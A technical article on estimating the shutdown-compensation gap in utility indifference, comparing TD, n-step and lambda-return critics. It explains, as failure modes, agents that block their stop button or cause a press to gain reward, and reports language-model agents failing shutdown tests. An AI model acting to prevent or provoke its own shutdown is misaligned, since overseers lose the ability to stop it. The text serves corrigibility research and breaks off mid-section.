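# Estimating shutdown and continuation values with one critic

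## The value gap at shutdown and why it is estimated

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, with numerical rewards. The agent tries actions and shifts towards the behaviour that brings the largest total reward. It can therefore gain by preventing its own shutdown, because it collects no more reward once it has stopped. If stopping yields more reward than continuing, it can instead gain by causing the shutdown. One proposed remedy, utility indifference, gives the agent a reward at shutdown equal to the reward it could expect from continuing minus the reward it can expect from stopping. A learning agent has to estimate both quantities, often with a single learned function, and an error in the difference (the gap) can leave it with an incentive to prevent or cause shutdown.

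### Rewards, values and critics

Suppose a warehouse robot carries crates to a packing table and has a stop button on its side. At each time step, the robot earns a reward of 1 if it delivers a crate. Its state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next: its position, its load, and whether someone has pressed the button. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

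The return from a given step is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the work has no fixed end. The value of a state is the expected return from it under a given policy, meaning the average return over all the ways things might go. For a robot that earns a reward of 1 by delivering a crate at every step forever, the value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

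In a real warehouse deliveries fail and aisles get blocked, and nobody can write the value down in advance. The robot learns it with a critic, a function that takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs a prediction of the return. Learning consists of nudging the prediction towards a target. One possible target is the full return: the algorithm waits until the end of the episode (one complete run of the task) and adds up the discounted rewards. Another is the one-step target,

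r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the critic's own prediction there. Bootstrapping is the name for this use of a prediction in place of rewards that have yet to arrive.

A full return is right on average but varies with every random event in the run. A one-step target depends on fewer random events but includes any error in the critic's estimate for s′. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe using one-step targets as accepting some bias to reduce variance. Bias is the average error of an estimate over many repetitions of the learning. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures their typical scatter. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, which equals the square of the bias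 plus the variance. An estimate that runs 3 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4, has a mean squared error of 9 + 16 = 25, so it typically misses by about 5.

### Why the button matters to a reward-maximiser

Suppose that the button ends the robot's work for good. The continuing value, V_C, is the expected future reward if no shutdown happens at this point, and the shutdown value, V_S, is the expected future reward if it does. Here V_C is 100 and V_S is 0. A supervisor will press the button with probability 0.5, but the robot can reduce this to 0.1 by giving up one delivery, worth a reward of 1, to stack crates in front of the button. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 if it stacks the crates. A policy that maximises reward therefore stacks the crates, even though the calculation includes no separate goal of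 survival.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove a general version in *Corrigibility*, using a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. If the payoff for shutting down is below one threshold, the agent does better by taking an action that makes a press less likely, even though the action is otherwise worse for it. If the payoff is above another threshold, the agent does better by causing the press. The second result worries them as much as the first, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it.

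A later theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches a similar conclusion from assumptions about preferences, six of which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it predicts without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers the outcome it predicts with one. One of the six is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether anyone has tampered with the button. Thorstad doubts that results of this kind show dangerous systems to be hard to shut down, because an agent may also have goals that count against resisting, such as respect for what people want. This is a fair objection to claims about agents in general, but it has less force for an agent that maximises a single sum of rewards. Most of the assumptions about consistent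 preference then hold by construction, and any goal that counts against resisting has to come from the reward itself.

Soares and colleagues reject a penalty for tampering because the agent would still gain from influencing the programmers in any way that the definition of tampering fails to cover. A reward function is also unlikely to favour shutdown by chance. Many decision problems represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that only a very particular reward function would make an agent choose such a state. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) put seven present-day language-model agents through 63,000 shutdown tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting, and none complied in every scenario.

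### Paying the difference

Let p be the probability of shutdown and C a payment that the agent receives only if shutdown happens. Its expected reward is then

(1 − p)V_C + p(V_S + C)

If C = V_C − V_S, the expression reduces to V_C for any p. In the example, the payment is 100. The robot now expects 100 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it stacks the crates, so it leaves the button alone.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the payment for any switch from one policy and reward function, π and R, to another pair, π′ and R′, after a history h of observations and actions:

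C = W(π, R, h) − W(π′, R′, h)

W is the agent's own estimate of its expected future reward. The first term, V_C, is the reward it expects under its present reward function if it keeps its present policy. The second, V_S, is the reward it expects under the new reward function and the new policy. Both are estimated from the same history. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if W equals the true expected reward and the agent plans optimally, the agent acts exactly as a maximiser of R would up to the switch, and exactly as a maximiser of R′ would afterwards. They specify that the calculation must use the agent's model of the world where it differs from the true one.

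Soares and colleagues interpret the same difference, V_C − V_S, as a bonus plus a penalty. The bonus, V_C, compensates the agent for what it loses by stopping, so it gains nothing by preventing a press of the shutdown button. The penalty, −V_S, cancels the value it expects after stopping, so it gains nothing by causing a press either.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of why the penalty matters. A robot at a concert hall is rewarded first for giving wristbands to adults at the door, and later for serving drinks to people who wear them. If it maximises the sum of both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, for an expected total of 0.99 per guest, compared with slightly under 0.5 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. A penalty at the change of job subtracts whatever the robot would gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging guests by appearance.

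The payment must also reflect the situation in which the button is pressed. In their model, Soares and colleagues set it earlier, from the expected reward given that the button stays unpressed, and they show how this goes wrong. Suppose a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so waiting is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm to press the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The payment then brings the value of shutdown to 10, so the agent values its prospects at 10 overall. Basing the payment on V_C at the moment of the press removes this incentive to build the arm. After tails, continuing is worth 0, so the payment makes shutdown worth 0 too, and the average stays at 5. This works only if the state includes the result of the coin. If the critic's input omits that result and the critic learned V_C from cases without a press,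 it will predict 10 after tails too.

Even exact compensation removes only the agent's incentive to influence the button. Soares and colleagues point out that an indifferent agent writing control software for heavy machinery will not give up any utility to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. Carey and Everitt (2023) add in *Human Control* that such an agent need not maintain equipment that matters only during shutdown. They can guarantee its obedience only under strong conditions, including that its earlier actions have left it able to stop.

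### Three kinds of shutdown

What counts as shutting down is not always obvious. A program on a single computer can save itself to disk and cut the power. But in an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent halfway through putting up a building would endanger people nearby if it stopped controlling all its machines at once. Carey and Everitt make the same point about a system that runs an electricity network. The size of the payment depends on which rewards follow the press. The warehouse robot can stop in three ways.

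In a final shutdown, the robot powers off and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning represents this with a terminal state, which Murphy defines as a state that leads only to itself with a reward of 0. V_S is therefore 0, and the gap equals V_C, which is 100.

During a pause, the robot stands still and then resumes. The Arbital article *Utility indifference* describes a version in which a button makes the agent output a null action for a few rounds. If the robot misses two steps and then resumes, V_S is 0.99² × 100 = 98.01. The gap is 1.99, the discounted value of the two missed deliveries.

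During a shutdown routine, the robot keeps acting but under a different reward. Suppose it drives to a parking bay, lowers its load, and receives 10 on the fifth step for being safely parked. Then V_S is 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6, and the gap is about 90.4. The designer chooses this reward. A reward of 200 would produce the same driving and parking, but V_S would be about 192 and the gap about −92, so the robot would receive a penalty at shutdown instead of a bonus.

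For any of these, write r_C and s′_C for the next reward and state if the robot carries on, and r_S and s′_S for those that follow if it stops. The one-step targets for the two branches are

V_C: r_C + γV(s′_C)

V_S: r_S + γV(s′_S)

and the full returns are

G_C = r_C,0 + γr_C,1 + γ²r_C,2 + …

G_S = r_S,0 + γr_S,1 + γ²r_S,2 + …

with r_C,0 and r_S,0 as other names for r_C and r_S. The continuing branch has the same form in every case. The shutdown branch changes with the kind of shutdown:

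| Kind of shutdown | One-step target for V_S | Full return for V_S | V_S in the example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pause of two steps | 0 + γV(paused, one step left) | 0 + 0 + γ² + γ³ + … | 98.01 | 1.99 |
| Shutdown routine | r_S + γV(s′_S), with rewards from R′ | discounted rewards from R′ until the robot has parked | 9.6 | 90.4 |

One critic can estimate values for both branches if the state records whether someone has pressed the button and how far the shutdown has progressed. Without that information, the critic could receive the same input for a robot that is standing still for two steps and a robot that is about to fetch a crate, and it would predict a blend of their values.

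### Why the gap is harder to estimate than either value

A designer cannot avoid estimation by fixing the payment in advance. Soares and colleagues observe that the expected reward from continuing may be unknown when the designer builds the agent, and that it can change greatly while the agent runs. If an agent starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery, it has a lot to lose from shutdown, and the old payment no longer covers the loss. Observation cannot replace estimation either. After any one press the robot either stops or continues, so at most one of G_C and G_S can be observed, and the payment is due before even that return is complete.

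The robot therefore estimates the gap by subtracting one prediction from another, which is unreliable when the gap is small, as it is for the pause. Suppose that each value estimate lies within 5 of the truth, an error of about 5% for values near 100. The estimate of V_C may then be anything from 95 to 105 and that of V_S anything from about 93 to 103, so the estimated gap may be anything from −8 to 12. Even the sign, which determines whether the robot receives a bonus or a charge, is uncertain. The subtraction gives the true gap of 2 only if the two errors match, as when both estimates are 4 too high.

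The same problem arises when estimates are averaged. If each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors are independent, the estimated gap has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50. Its standard deviation is therefore about 7, more than three times the actual gap of 2. Averaging n independent pairs of estimates reduces the variance to 50/n, but it would not reduce bias if the estimates had any. Bringing the standard deviation down to 0.5, a quarter of the gap, takes 200 pairs, whereas a single estimate already gives either value to within about 5%.

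When a shutdown is final, V_S is 0 by definition, so the error in the gap is just the error in V_C, about 5 in 100. A critic that is adequate for this case may still be useless for a robot that stops for only two steps.

A payment based on poor estimates may even be worse than no payment, as the example of the crates in front of the button shows. With a two-step pause and no payment, stacking the crates lowers the chance of a press by 0.4, which saves the robot 0.4 × 1.99, or about 0.8, in expected reward. Stacking them also reduces its reward by 1, so the robot leaves the button alone. Now suppose the robot receives a payment of 12 for pausing, because the estimate of V_C is 5 too high and the estimate of V_S is 5 too low. Pausing is then worth 110 to the robot, and carrying on is worth 100. If the robot's behaviour comes to follow the rewards it actually receives, and not just the critic's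 estimates, the payment gives it a new reason to get the button pressed, since an action that reduces its reward by 1 and raises the chance of a press by 0.4 gains it 4 in return.

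## The case for bootstrapping both values from one critic

Whenever continuing and shutting down lead to a common state, one-step bootstrapping gives the two value estimates matching errors, and these cancel in the gap. Call that state m, and suppose that the critic predicts V(m) + e there, where V(m) is the true value and e is the error. If each branch reaches m after one step, the two targets are

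V_C: r_C + γ(V(m) + e)

V_S: r_S + γ(V(m) + e)

and their difference is r_C − r_S. The critic's prediction drops out, and its error goes with it, whatever its size. Only the difference between two immediate rewards remains to be estimated.

If the branches arrive at different times, a little of the error survives. The warehouse robot that pauses for two steps resumes in the state s where it stopped. One-step learning sets the value of the last paused step to γV̂(s), where the hat marks an estimate, and the value of the step before it to γ²V̂(s). The estimated gap is therefore

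V̂(s) − γ²V̂(s) = (1 − 0.99²)V̂(s) = 0.0199 × V̂(s)

If the critic predicts 105 instead of 100, the estimated gap is 2.09 instead of 1.99. With unrelated errors of that size, even its sign was uncertain. (After a final shutdown there is no later state to share, so nothing cancels.)

### The variance of the estimated gap

In most tasks the branches meet later than this, or only on some runs, and the rewards before they meet are noisy. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, calculate how much error remains in the difference between two values in these cases. Learning by bootstrapping is usually called temporal difference (TD) learning, and they study its one-step form.

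Cheikhi and Russo's critic is a table with one entry for each state. The data are a batch of n independent trajectories, each run until it ends. The states have the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state. Cheikhi and Russo treat discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the trajectory ends at each step, so they can add up rewards without discounting them. TD picks the table in which each state's entry equals the reward received plus the next state's entry, averaged over all recorded visits to that state. The full-return method instead averages the returns of the trajectories that visited the state.

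As n grows, the variance of the gap that TD estimates between two states s and s′ approaches a limit once it is multiplied by n:

n · Var(V̂(s) − V̂(s′)) → Σₓ (E[N(x)|s] − E[N(x)|s′])² σ²(x) / E[N(x)]

The sum is over all states x, and N(x) is the number of times a trajectory visits x. E[N(x)|s] and E[N(x)|s′] are the average numbers of visits for trajectories that start from s and s′. E[N(x)] is the average over all trajectories in the data, so the table's entry for x is estimated from about n · E[N(x)] visits. σ²(x) is the variance, over a single step from x, of the reward plus the true value of the next state.

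A short argument shows where the formula comes from. Take the average, over the recorded visits to x, of the reward plus the next state's true value, subtract V(x), and call the result δ(x). This is the sampling error that arises at x alone, and its variance is about σ²(x) / (n · E[N(x)]). It enters the estimate for s once for every visit that a trajectory from s is expected to make to x. With a large batch, then,

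V̂(s) − V(s) ≈ Σₓ E[N(x)|s] δ(x)

Subtracting the same expression for s′ leaves each δ(x) with the weight E[N(x)|s] − E[N(x)|s′]. Sampling errors at different states are uncorrelated, so the variance of the difference is the sum over states of the squared weight times the variance of δ(x), which is the formula. A state that both branches visit equally often on average has a weight of 0, so its noise does not affect the variance.

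The covariance of the two value estimates follows from the same formula. Covariance is the average product of two errors, and it is large when they tend to go in the same direction. First put the end of the episode in place of s′. Its value is exactly 0 and no visits follow it, so the formula gives the variance of a single value:

n · Var(V̂(s)) → Σₓ E[N(x)|s]² σ²(x) / E[N(x)]

The variance of any difference equals the two separate variances minus twice the covariance. Expanding the square in the gap formula produces the two separate variances and a cross term, so the cross term has to be minus twice the covariance:

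n · Cov(V̂(s), V̂(s′)) → Σₓ E[N(x)|s] E[N(x)|s′] σ²(x) / E[N(x)]

No term in this sum can be negative, so every noisy state that both branches can reach makes the two errors more alike.

In *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?*, Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues (2020) derive a covariance matrix of the same form for discounted values, using data with equally many sampled transitions from every state. They also prove a large-sample lower bound on the largest error at any state, which applies to any method that uses the same samples and must also handle slightly different environments. A version of TD that averages its successive tables attains this bound. Because the bound concerns the worst single value, it does not by itself make TD the best estimator of a gap between two values, but the gap's variance can be calculated from the same covariance matrix.

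### A pause with eighteen shared steps

Suppose the robot is riding a goods lift and scanning crate labels for an average reward of 1 per step. If someone presses the button, the robot stops scanning for one step, earning 0 on average, but the lift still carries it to the next floor. Whether or not it paused, the robot is then in the same state, with 18 steps of work left. A fluctuating energy charge gives every step's reward a variance of 1, including the paused step. Half of the n recorded trajectories begin with a press. Without discounting, the true gap between the two values is 1.

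Each of the two starting states occurs in half of the trajectories, so E[N(x)] is 1/2 for both. It is 1 for each of the 18 later states, since every trajectory passes through them. Multiplied by n, the variance of either value under TD is

1/(1/2) + 18 × 1/1 = 2 + 18 = 20

The covariance is 18, because only the 18 common states contribute to it, and the correlation is 18/20 = 0.9. The variance of the gap is 20 + 20 − 2 × 18 = 4, all of which comes from the first step on each branch.

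A full return contains the noise of all 19 steps, and only half of the trajectories start in a given state, so the variance of either value estimate is 19/(1/2) = 38. No trajectory starts in both states, so the two estimates are independent and the variance of the gap is 38 + 38 = 76. To estimate the gap with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of its true size, TD needs 4/0.1² = 400 trajectories and the full-return method needs 7,600. To estimate either value alone with the same standard deviation, TD needs 2,000 trajectories and the full-return method needs 3,800.

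TD reduces the variance of the gap in two ways. First, it uses all n trajectories to estimate what happens after the lift, whichever way they began, which lowers the variance of each value from 38 to 20. If the two errors were independent, the variance of the gap would then be 40. Second, because both values use the same estimate of what happens after the lift, their shared error cancels in the gap, which lowers its variance to 4.

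Cancellation is also the reason for using a single critic. If two critics each learned from their own batch of n trajectories, their estimates would each have a variance of 20 and their errors would be independent, so the variance of the gap would be 40. That is ten times as large as with one critic, even though the pair used twice as much data.

### Pooling and crossing time

How much TD gains on a single value depends on how many other trajectories it can borrow from. Cheikhi and Russo prove in their Theorem 7.2 that one number, which they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient, gives the ratio of TD's mean squared error to that of full returns. If no trajectory visits a state twice, the ratio is easy to derive from the formulas above. Let P(s) be the share of trajectories that visit s. The full-return method averages about n · P(s) returns, and the variance of one return is the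 sum of the variances of its steps, so

n · Var(full-return estimate of V(s)) → Σₓ E[N(x)|s] σ²(x) / P(s)

Dividing TD's variance by this one leaves a weighted average, over the states x that follow s, of

P(s) · E[N(x)|s] / E[N(x)]

This expression is the fraction of the trajectories through x that passed through s first. The average gives more weight to states that are noisier and visited more often. If nearly all the trajectories through the later states bypass s, the ratio is close to 0 and TD is far more accurate. If they all come from s, the ratio is 1 and TD has no advantage. In the lift example, the fraction is 1 for the first step and 1/2 for the other 18, so the average is 10/19, the same as 20/38.

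The gain from bootstrapping can be very large when a value depends on a rare event, such as a breakdown. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) prove that, for data made up of short pieces of trajectory, the limiting variance has the same form as the one above for a single value. They then apply this result to chains of states in which the event takes a time exponential in the number of states, although each step to a neighbouring state remains reasonably likely. To keep the error small relative to the value, full returns need exponentially long trajectories or exponentially many of them. TD's relative variance grows at most as the cube of the number of states, because TD can combine estimates from ordinary steps that appear many times in the data. These results concern single values rather than the gap between two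 branches. Under TD, a rare event beyond the point where the branches meet cancels from that gap anyway.

With TD, the accuracy of an estimated gap between two values depends on how soon the two branches meet. Cheikhi and Russo define the crossing time of two states as the expected time until trajectories from them visit a common state, under the most favourable pairing. This pairing links the trajectories' random events so that they meet as early as possible, while each trajectory keeps the right probabilities when considered alone. The pairing is used only in the proof, so the data need not be collected in pairs. Theorem 8.4 bounds TD's error in the difference in terms of the crossing time, and the bound does not depend on how long the task continues after the trajectories meet.

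The reasoning behind a bound of this type takes only a few lines. Suppose that the paired trajectories meet after T steps on average and stay together from then on. Let a(x) and b(x) be the average numbers of visits to x before the meeting, from s and from s′. Visits after the meeting are equal, so E[N(x)|s] − E[N(x)|s′] = a(x) − b(x). Neither number is negative, so (a(x) − b(x))² is at most a(x)² + b(x)². And E[N(x)] is at least P(s) · a(x), because the trajectories through s supply at least that many visits, and for the same reason it is at least P(s′) · b(x). Hence

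(a(x) − b(x))² / E[N(x)] ≤ a(x)/P(s) + b(x)/P(s′)

Adding up over all states, and writing σ²max for the variance of the noisiest step, gives

n · Var(gap under TD) ≤ σ²max · T · (1/P(s) + 1/P(s′))

Full returns face a limit from the other side, a lower bound on their error that Cheikhi and Russo give in Proposition 8.1. If no trajectory visits both states, the two estimates use separate data and their variances add up. With at least L steps left on average from either state, and a variance of at least σ²min in each, the result is

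n · Var(gap under full returns) ≥ σ²min · L · (1/P(s) + 1/P(s′))

The two expressions differ only in the noise level and in whether they contain T or L. In the lift example, every step has a variance of 1, T is 1 and L is 19, so the bounds are 1 × (2 + 2) = 4 and 19 × (2 + 2) = 76. Both are exact. If the robot had 1,000 steps of work left after the lift, TD's bound would still be 4 and the other would be about 4,000.

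A rarely pressed button makes the estimate noisier under either method. If only one trajectory in a hundred begins with a press, 1/P(s′) rises from 2 to 100. The variance of the gap rises from 4 to about 101 with TD, and from 76 to about 1,919 with full returns. The ratio stays at 19, but both variances are now large because both methods have to learn the first step after a press from the few trajectories that contain one.

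### Layered chains, with the meeting point early and late

Cheikhi and Russo tested the theory on a chain of layers with five states each, where a trajectory passes through one state per layer. They estimated values from batches of 2,000 trajectories and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. With 120 layers, TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than that of full returns for single values, and up to 100 times smaller for differences between values.

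A simplified chain shows why the numbers are about this size. Each step has a variance of 1 and leads to each of the five states in the next layer with equal probability, so a state occurs in a fifth of the trajectories. With full returns, the variance of a value estimate, scaled by n, is 5 × 120 = 600. With TD, it is 5 for the first step plus 1 for each of the other 119, a total of 124, because TD estimates those later steps from the whole batch. The ratio is 4.8 and cannot exceed 5, the number of states that share the later data. For the difference between the values of two states in the first layer, the variance is 1,200 with full returns and 5 + 5 = 10 with TD. This ratio is 120, and it grows with the length of the chain.

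The experiment suits TD well, since trajectories in a narrow chain keep running into each other. In a second experiment, Cheikhi and Russo moved the point where trajectories meet towards the end of the chain, and the benefit vanished. The same thing happens in the lift example if the total stays at 19 steps but the branches meet later:

| Steps before the branches meet | Variance of each value, TD | Correlation, TD | Variance of the gap, TD | Variance of the gap, full returns |
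|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.58 | 20 | 76 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.31 | 40 | 76 |
| 19 (they never meet) | 38 | 0 | 76 | 76 |

Even in the last row TD does no worse than full returns, and Cheikhi and Russo prove that, in the limit of large samples, this holds for differences in general. So a designer who can rely on a table and the Markov property loses nothing in the long run by bootstrapping. But the size of the gain depends on how the designer describes the states. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* also warns that a rich enough representation removes the benefit, because no two trajectories then visit the same state. For example, if the robot's log kept a permanent record of the pause, the two branches would never share a state.

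### Discounts close to 1

A high discount factor γ makes values large and hard to estimate, and most of the difficulty comes from a part that all states share. In *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance*, Devraj and Meyn (2020) study Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action under the best policy. They split each value into a constant, η/(1 − γ), where η is the average reward or cost per step, and a term that depends on the state and action and stays bounded as γ approaches 1. For the warehouse robot, η is 1 and the constant is 100. An error of 0.05 in the average reward per step shifts every value in the table by 5.

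Devraj and Meyn trace the slowness of Q-learning to the high variance of this constant. The constant doesn't affect which action is best, so they propose a method that ignores errors in it. With the best step size, the limiting covariance of ordinary Q-learning grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). In their method it grows with the square of 1/(1 − ρ\*γ), where ρ\* is below 1 and reflects how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process. For γ = 0.99 and ρ\* = 0.9, the squares are 10,000 and about 84. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) gives a related result for learning the values of a fixed policy with TD. The expected squared error in the average value over all states grows like 1/(1 − γ)², but the error in the differences around that average does not.

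This is independent evidence for cancellation, from analyses that don't involve pairing trajectories. It also explains the remainder in the two-step pause. The delay multiplies the constant by γ², so the gap retains (1 − γ²)/(1 − γ) = 1.99 times the average reward per step. An error of 0.05 in η therefore shifts the gap by only about 0.1.

### When the critic keeps learning

The formulas so far describe a table fitted to a fixed batch, whereas a working robot continually updates its critic. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, study a closer case in which TD learns in phases. In each phase, the algorithm samples n short trajectories from every state, then updates all entries at once using the previous phase's predictions. Each update adds new noise, so the estimates never settle completely. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the long-run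 variance of these estimates is still no larger than that of an average of n full returns. This is again due to pooling, because trajectories that end in different states bring in predictions based on different earlier data.

Without this variety, TD has no advantage over full returns in estimating single values. Pan and Schölkopf ran 2,500 phases on a loop of eight states with a discount factor of 0.99. When the agent always moved to the next state, TD had the same error as full returns. When the agent had a 25% chance of staying where it was, TD's variance fell, even though the task had become more random.

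The gap can do much better than the single values in the deterministic case. Suppose that two states both lead with certainty to the same next state m, and that each step has a reward variance of v. In the phased setting their new entries are

V̂(s) = average of n rewards from s + γ · (previous entry for m)

V̂(s′) = average of n rewards from s′ + γ · (previous entry for m)

In the long run, the variance of either TD value is v/n times 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or about 50v/n, the same as for full returns. But both lines use the same previous entry for m, which cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is therefore 2v/n, about 50 times smaller than the roughly 100v/n for full returns.

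The cancellation is exact here because both entries use the same version of the prediction for m. A critic that updates one state at a time does not guarantee this. Suppose that presses are rare, and that the robot last updated its entry for the paused state when the prediction for m was 103. Since then, it has updated the entry for continuing many times, and the prediction for m has fallen to 100. The difference between the stored entries is then wrong by up to 3γ, or about 3, which is more than the gap for a two-step pause. The designer can avoid this error by having the robot compute both one-step targets from the current critic when a payment falls due, instead of subtracting stored entries. This requires an estimate of the next reward and the next state on the branch that the robot does not take. Replaying old transitions until the table stops changing has the same effect, and brings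 the critic close to the batch solution that Cheikhi and Russo analyse.

The theory is less informative for moderate amounts of data. Pan and Schölkopf cover phased updates and independently sampled transitions, and leave open whether their results extend to an agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience. Khamaru and colleagues simulated averaged TD on a chain of two states, with 8/(1 − γ)² and 8/(1 − γ)³ samples, which would be 80,000 and 8 million for a discount factor γ of 0.99. As γ approached 1, the error at the worse of the two states grew faster than the theoretical optimum, even though the same method is optimal in the limit of infinite data. They fixed this with a variant that periodically recentres its updates on a more careful estimate. Neither paper measured the error in the difference between two values at these sample sizes. A neural network may also err differently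 on the two branches even before they meet, since it has no separate entry for each state.

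## The case for n-step returns, lambda-returns and eligibility traces

If the critic errs differently on the two branches, a one-step estimate of the gap includes almost the whole difference between the errors. The designer can reduce this bias by counting more of the rewards the agent actually receives before relying on the critic, but each extra reward adds noise. N-step returns and lambda-returns let the designer choose any compromise between the one-step target and the full return.

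### From n-step returns to traces

The n-step return adds up n observed rewards and then uses the critic's prediction at the state the agent has reached:

G_n = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV̂(sₙ)

With n = 1 this is the one-step target. If the episode ends within n steps, it is the full return.

The lambda-return is a weighted average of the n-step returns for every n, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra step:

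G_λ = (1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …)

The factor 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1. For λ = 0.9 the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and the average length is 1/(1 − λ) = 10 steps. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step target, and setting it to 1 gives the full return.

Computed directly, a lambda-return is complete only when the episode ends. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, showed how to spread the work over the episode. The method uses the TD error, which is the one-step target minus the current prediction:

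δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

Adding up discounted TD errors gives an n-step return, because every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

G_n − V̂(s₀) = δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₙ₋₁

Now average over n. The first error, δ₀, occurs in every n-step return, so its weight is 1. The next, δ₁, occurs in all of them except G₁, so its weight is λ. In general δᵢ occurs only in returns longer than i steps, whose weights add up to λⁱ. Hence

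G_λ − V̂(s₀) = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

This is how far the prediction for the starting state lies below its target. A visit to a state at step t should therefore receive a share (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ of the TD error at each later step k. An eligibility trace z keeps track of these shares for every state s:

z_t(s) = γλ · z_{t−1}(s) + (1 if the agent is in s at step t, otherwise 0)

At each step the algorithm changes V̂(s) by αδ_t z_t(s), where α is a small step size. By step k, a visit at step t has faded to (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ, exactly the share it should receive. Over the whole episode, the changes to V̂(s) add up to

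α Σₖ δₖ zₖ(s) = α Σₜ (δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …)

where the sum on the right runs over the steps t at which the agent was in s. Each bracket is a lambda-return minus the current prediction. The trace adds up the same terms in a different order, so it produces the same total update. The match is exact if the algorithm saves up its changes until the episode ends, and close if it applies small changes at every step.

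Sutton exchanged the sums in this way for λ = 1 without discounting, then introduced λ to give recent predictions a larger share of each correction. The discounted trace is now standard and appears, for example, in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Sutton also tested different values of λ on a random walk over five states in a row, using 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the algorithm went through each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error. After a single pass, the best λ was about 0.3. One-step learning was slower because each walk passed its outcome back by only one state. A robot whose button is rarely pressed has the same problem. With one-step learning, a reward that arrives five steps after a press affects the prediction at the press only after several more presses. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the trace passes back (0.99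 × 0.9)⁵, or 56%, of the TD error at once.

### The bias of the gap

Let e(s) be the critic's error at state s, so that V̂(s) = V(s) + e(s). Write s_C,n and s_S,n for the states that the continuing and shutdown branches have reached after n steps. The n observed rewards are right on average, so the expected n-step return on the continuing branch is V_C + γⁿE[e(s_C,n)]. The same holds for the shutdown branch, and subtracting gives

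bias of the gap = γⁿ (E[e(s_C,n)] − E[e(s_S,n)])

An error common to both branches cancels for every n, as it does with one-step targets.

With the right n, the estimated gap can be exact even if the critic is untrained. Suppose the critic predicts 0 for every state when the warehouse robot faces a two-step pause. After one step, the robot's state is worth 100 if it carried on and 99 if it has one step of the pause left. The critic's errors are −100 and −99, so the bias in the gap is 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, and the one-step estimate is 1 instead of 1.99. After two steps, the robot is working again on both branches, so the errors are equal. The two-step estimate of the gap is therefore 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, which is correct, although the estimates of both values are still far too low.

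If the difference between the errors is the same number d at every step, the bias of the lambda-return is the weighted average of the n-step biases:

(1 − λ)(γ + λγ² + λ²γ³ + …)d = dγ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ)

A fully trained tabular critic has no such bias. Daley, White and Machado note in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that learning from any weighted average of n-step returns converges to the true values if the step sizes shrink suitably. The error e therefore describes a critic that has not finished learning or cannot represent the true values.

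### The variance, and how long the error lasts

Take the critic as given, and suppose that every TD error has variance σ² and that TD errors at different steps are uncorrelated. A lambda-return gives the TD error i steps ahead a weight of (γλ)ⁱ, so its variance is

σ²(1 + (γλ)² + (γλ)⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²λ²)

If separate trajectories supply the returns for the two branches, the variances add:

variance of the gap = 2σ²/(1 − γ²λ²)

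For n-step returns, the same reasoning gives 2σ²(1 − γ²ⁿ)/(1 − γ²).

The table shows the result for γ = 0.99, σ = 1 and d = 2 under two assumptions about the critic. In the first, the difference of 2 lasts for the rest of the episode. In the second, the robot pauses for four steps, and the critic is 2 too low at the three paused states that follow the press because it has rarely been trained on them. From the fourth step on, the robot is back at work and the critic is accurate.

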